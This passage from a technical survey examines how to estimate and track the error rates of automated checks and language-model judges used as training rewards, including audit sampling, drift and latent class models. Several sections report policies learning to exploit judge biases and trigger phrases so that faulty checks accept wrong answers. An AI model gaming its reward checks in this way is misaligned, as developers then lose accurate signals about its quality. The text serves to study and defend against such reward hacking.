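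Ackerman, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes*, consider transportability plausible for a random internal sample but are more doubtful about external samples and internal convenience samples. A developer who labels only short answers, because they are quick to read, would miss a judge's bias toward long ones. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* points out that validation data sometimes already exist. A developer may have bug reports, for example, but users report only the failures they notice.

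During training, a validation sample is internal only until the next policy update. After that, the developer is using error rates estimated on an earlier policy.

*Common misconceptions about validation studies* (2020) stresses that the sampling method determines which rates a substudy can estimate. The table gives approximate 95% margins for one check in the running example, with 200 labels and a precisely known pass rate:

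| Outputs labelled | TPR | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | ±0.09 | ±0.06 | ±0.12 |
| 100 that passed and 100 that failed | ±0.10 | ±0.03 | ±0.10 |
| 100 good and 100 bad | ±0.06 | ±0.08 | no direct estimate |

Sampling by verdict estimates the predictive values directly. To estimate the TPR and FPR from the same labels, the developer has to weight them to correct for the uneven sampling. The 100 labelled passes represent 340 outputs and the 100 labelled fails represent 660, so each pass counts 3.4 times and each fail 6.6 times. About 53 of the labelled passes and 3 of the labelled fails are good, which gives weighted totals of 180 good outputs that passed and 20 that failed. The TPR is therefore 0.90, instead of the unweighted 0.95 found earlier.

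Sampling outputs by their true quality requires knowing that quality beforehand. El Mansouri and colleagues met this requirement by corrupting half of their labelled examples. The resulting error rates apply to a policy only if the check detects the policy's own mistakes as often as it detects the artificial ones. The PPV can't be estimated directly from this sample because the developer chose the share of good outputs.

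Random sampling works poorly when good outputs are rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 contains about ten cases, and if the algorithm detects nine of them, the interval for its TPR runs from about 0.6 to almost 1. Labelling equal numbers of predicted cases and predicted non-cases would include more true cases, but the estimate then needs weights to correct for the uneven sampling. *Overcoming data challenges through enriched validation and targeted sampling* notes that weighting works only if every output has some chance of being in the sample. A developer who labels only accepted outputs therefore can't recover the TPR with any weights.

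### Error rates after selection

Greenland and Kleinbaum warn that a study's misclassification rates need not match the population's, and this applies directly to selected outputs. In an extreme case, a developer measures a check's error rates on outputs that the same check has already accepted. If the check gives the same results again, every output passes, so the TPR and FPR are both 1 and J is zero, however good the check was before selection.

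Selecting with other checks can have a similar effect. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that passed two of the running example's checks, then applies the third. If errors are independent, the third check still has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 on these outputs. In the model where all three checks share one verdict half the time, its TPR on these outputs is 0.95 and its FPR is 0.87. A developer who used the rates from unselected outputs would then expect the third check to raise the share of good outputs from 64% to 89%, but the share would rise only to 66%.

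### An audit of 200 accepted outputs

Suppose a developer labels 200 randomly chosen outputs that a check accepted, and 24 turn out to be wrong. The estimated PPV is 176/200 = 0.88. With the variance formula in Nouri and colleagues, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 0.045,

so the PPV probably lies between 0.835 and 0.925.

This is the right figure for rejection sampling, but training depends on J, and J depends on the rejected outputs too. If the check accepts 40% of all outputs, the same audit is compatible with very different checks:

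| Share of rejected outputs that are good | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.48 |

The last row is realistic. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers to mathematics problems that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of the answers they agreed were correct found one mistake. The abstract gives the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones. The manual review covered only answers that both models had called correct, so it can't show how many correct answers they missed.

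An audit of this size can easily miss a rare error that the policy could learn to exploit. If 1% of accepted outputs contain such an error, the sample will include two on average and none 13% of the time. Two cases among 24 wrong outputs may not look like a pattern. Finding no cases would rule out only rates above about 1.5%.

Exploitation can also begin long after an early audit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi survey, policies took 68 to 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases that researchers had planted in a rubric judge, and never exploited the other two. Deliberately searching for inputs that trigger judge errors finds more of them than random sampling does, but can still miss some. In another study in the survey, researchers searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted and retrained the judge to reject them. Retraining prevented all eight collapses seen with the original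 judge, but a new search found other texts that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Estimating how often checks err together takes more labels than estimating the error rate of a single check, because joint errors are rarer. To estimate an FPR of 0.2 to within a quarter of its value, a developer needs about 250 labelled bad outputs. If two such checks err independently, both pass a bad output 4% of the time, and estimating that rate equally well takes about 1,500 labelled bad outputs. For three checks, the joint rate is 0.8% and the number needed is about 7,600. The number of rates to estimate also grows quickly, since three checks have three separate FPRs but seven independent probabilities for their combined verdicts on bad outputs.

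Detecting a strong correlation between the checks' errors is much easier than measuring a weak one. Among 100 bad outputs, about one would pass all three checks if their errors were independent, compared with about ten in the shared-verdict model. To detect this difference, the developer has to run every check on the same labelled outputs.

### How far error rates move

The sharpest change appears in *Variation in Verification*. Qwen2.5-72B, judging mathematics without an answer key, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B (the rise in FPR from 0.32 to 0.83 mentioned earlier). The TPR hardly changed. The comparison used problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so a different choice of problems doesn't explain the gap.

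If the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and half of the stronger model's answers are right, a matrix correction that still used the old FPR of 0.32 would estimate the model's accuracy at 90%.

These results compare different models, not stages of one training run, so Gupta and Joshi treat drift as a hypothesis for checks that have an answer key. They cite direct evidence of drift for a reward that used the policy's most common answer in place of an answer key. In one run, this reward was right about 80% of the time at first but only 48% of the time roughly 260 steps later, even though the policy's average reward kept rising.

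Xu and colleagues' result is weaker evidence of drift. They report that the share of training questions with at least one wrongly rejected answer climbed to about half by the end of training, but this share is cumulative, so it would climb even if the error rate stayed the same.

Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, described earlier, suggests that a better judge doesn't necessarily have more stable error rates. The table gives the J of two judges on each model's answers:

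| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Gemma 4 31B was the better judge in every comparison, but in biology its J differed by 0.35 between the two models, compared with 0.29 for Mistral Large. The intervals for these gaps overlap heavily, so we can safely conclude only that using the stronger judge did not remove the problem. Fiedler also simulated a judge with a J of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on another. Correcting the verdicts on both models with one shared set of error rates made the comparison more biased than leaving them uncorrected.

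Repeating the audit of accepted outputs doesn't reliably detect drift, because the PPV can rise while the check gets worse. If the share of good outputs rises from 20% to 50% and the FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the PPV of the example check rises from 0.53 to 0.64. Small changes are also hard to detect. After a first audit that found a PPV of 0.88, a second audit of 200 outputs would detect a fall to 0.78 about three times in four, but a fall to 0.83 less than a third of the time.

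Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. That is enough for reporting a result, but a developer who wants to stop a run before it collapses needs audits during training too. *Optimal multiwave validation of secondary use data with outcome and exposure misclassification* describes a way to collect labels in stages, using each wave of audits to choose the most informative records for the next. For a policy, early waves might show that most errors occur in one answer format, and later waves could concentrate on that format. The method assumes that unaudited records resemble audited ones with the same known features. This assumption probably fails if reviewers skip outputs they find too hard to judge.

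### What fresh labels buy in training

Cai and colleagues run a substudy during training. A rule-based checker scores every answer, and a small language model rechecks about 10% of the rejected ones to keep the estimate of the false negative rate (FNR) current for their forward correction. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and the small model rechecks 60 of the rejected answers and finds that 12 are correct. Then about 120 of the 600 rejected answers are correct, and the FNR is about 120/520 = 0.23.

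With only 60 rechecks, the false negative rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.31. Pooling rechecks from many updates narrows the range but mixes in answers from older policies. The small model's errors also affect the estimate, since it would miss any false negatives it shares with the rules. Rechecking only rejections can't reveal false positives.

Xu and colleagues recheck every rejection during training instead of a sample, and an answer earns the reward if either the rules or their checker, TinyV, accepts it. TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 159,000 examples labelled by language models. On questions chosen because they had produced false negatives, the rules found no correct answer for about 50% of prompts early in training, compared with 35% when larger language models judged the answers. A prompt contributes nothing to GRPO when all its answers are rejected,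 so reversing false rejections restores some of the lost signal. TinyV added about 6% to the training time.

Averaged over four tests, TinyV raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of that came from one test, HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues assembled from questions with answers that are hard to check:

| Policy and reward | HardVerify-Math | Average of the other three tests |
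|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 56.9% |

The last column may understate the benefit, because the same rule-based checker graded those three tests and would reject correct answers in unusual formats. But Gupta and Joshi note that the paper doesn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers. Those false positives add to the rule-based checker's, and a policy might learn to trigger them.

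False positives that the policy has already learned to trigger are much harder to fix. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty arithmetic check with a perfect one at regular intervals. When errors had made training plateau, using the perfect check every tenth step was enough to make training slower rather than stalled. For the error that caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing it required the perfect check every second step. This is probably because, on the ten-step schedule, the faulty check rewards the harmful habit on nine steps for each one on which the perfect check penalizes it.

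In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working, so the faulty check's FPR still rose to 1. That check then passed every answer, so the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect check. Each step scored 256 answers, so a 500-step run needs 12,800 trusted verdicts if the perfect check is used at one step in ten, and 64,000 if it is used at one in two. A computer can supply these verdicts for sums, but for medical advice, experts would have to review half the training data at the higher rate.

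Labels help more when the developer chooses carefully what to label. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy trained on its own majority answers, with trusted labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked problems at random. In Zhang's study of leaky unit tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false positives. Labels chosen this way are useful for repairing a reward, but they give a biased estimate of its error rates unless the developer knows each output's chance of selection and weights the labels accordingly.

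### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

The latent class models described earlier, including the Dawid–Skene method, need no trusted labels. They treat the truth as hidden and estimate the share of good outputs and the error rates that best explain how often each pattern of verdicts occurs.

Three checks produce eight patterns of passes and fails. The frequencies of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven are independent. If errors are conditionally independent, there are also seven unknowns: the share of good outputs, three TPRs and three FPRs. The data are then just sufficient to estimate them, provided that the checks are better than chance. Otherwise, there is no way to identify which of the two hidden groups is the good one. If each pair of checks can also have one covariance among good outputs and another among bad ones, there are six more unknowns, and the data can no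 longer determine them all.

With three checks, the model can't reveal that the independence assumption is wrong. In the running example, it recovers the true values if errors are independent. In the shared-verdict model, it still fits the pattern frequencies perfectly, but with the wrong answers:

| | True value | Estimate assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good outputs | 0.20 | 0.30 |
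| TPR of each check | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| FPR of each check | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The model treats shared mistakes as evidence of quality, as it did with the two antibody tests for sheep. If a policy learns a phrase that makes every check pass, its estimated success rate will approach 100%.

Two checks can be enough if the developer has outputs from two policies with different success rates. Each policy gives three independent frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns (two success rates, two TPRs and two FPRs). But this requires each check to have the same error rates on both policies. That assumption is least safe when the policies are two stages of one training run, which would be the obvious choice.

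With more checks, the developer can model some of the dependence between the checks' errors, but still has to decide which checks may share errors and in what form. A few trusted labels can test that decision. In the example above, the model that assumes independence implies that 99.8% of the outputs passing all three checks are good, but the true share is 66%. A reviewer who labels 20 of these outputs can expect to find about seven bad ones.
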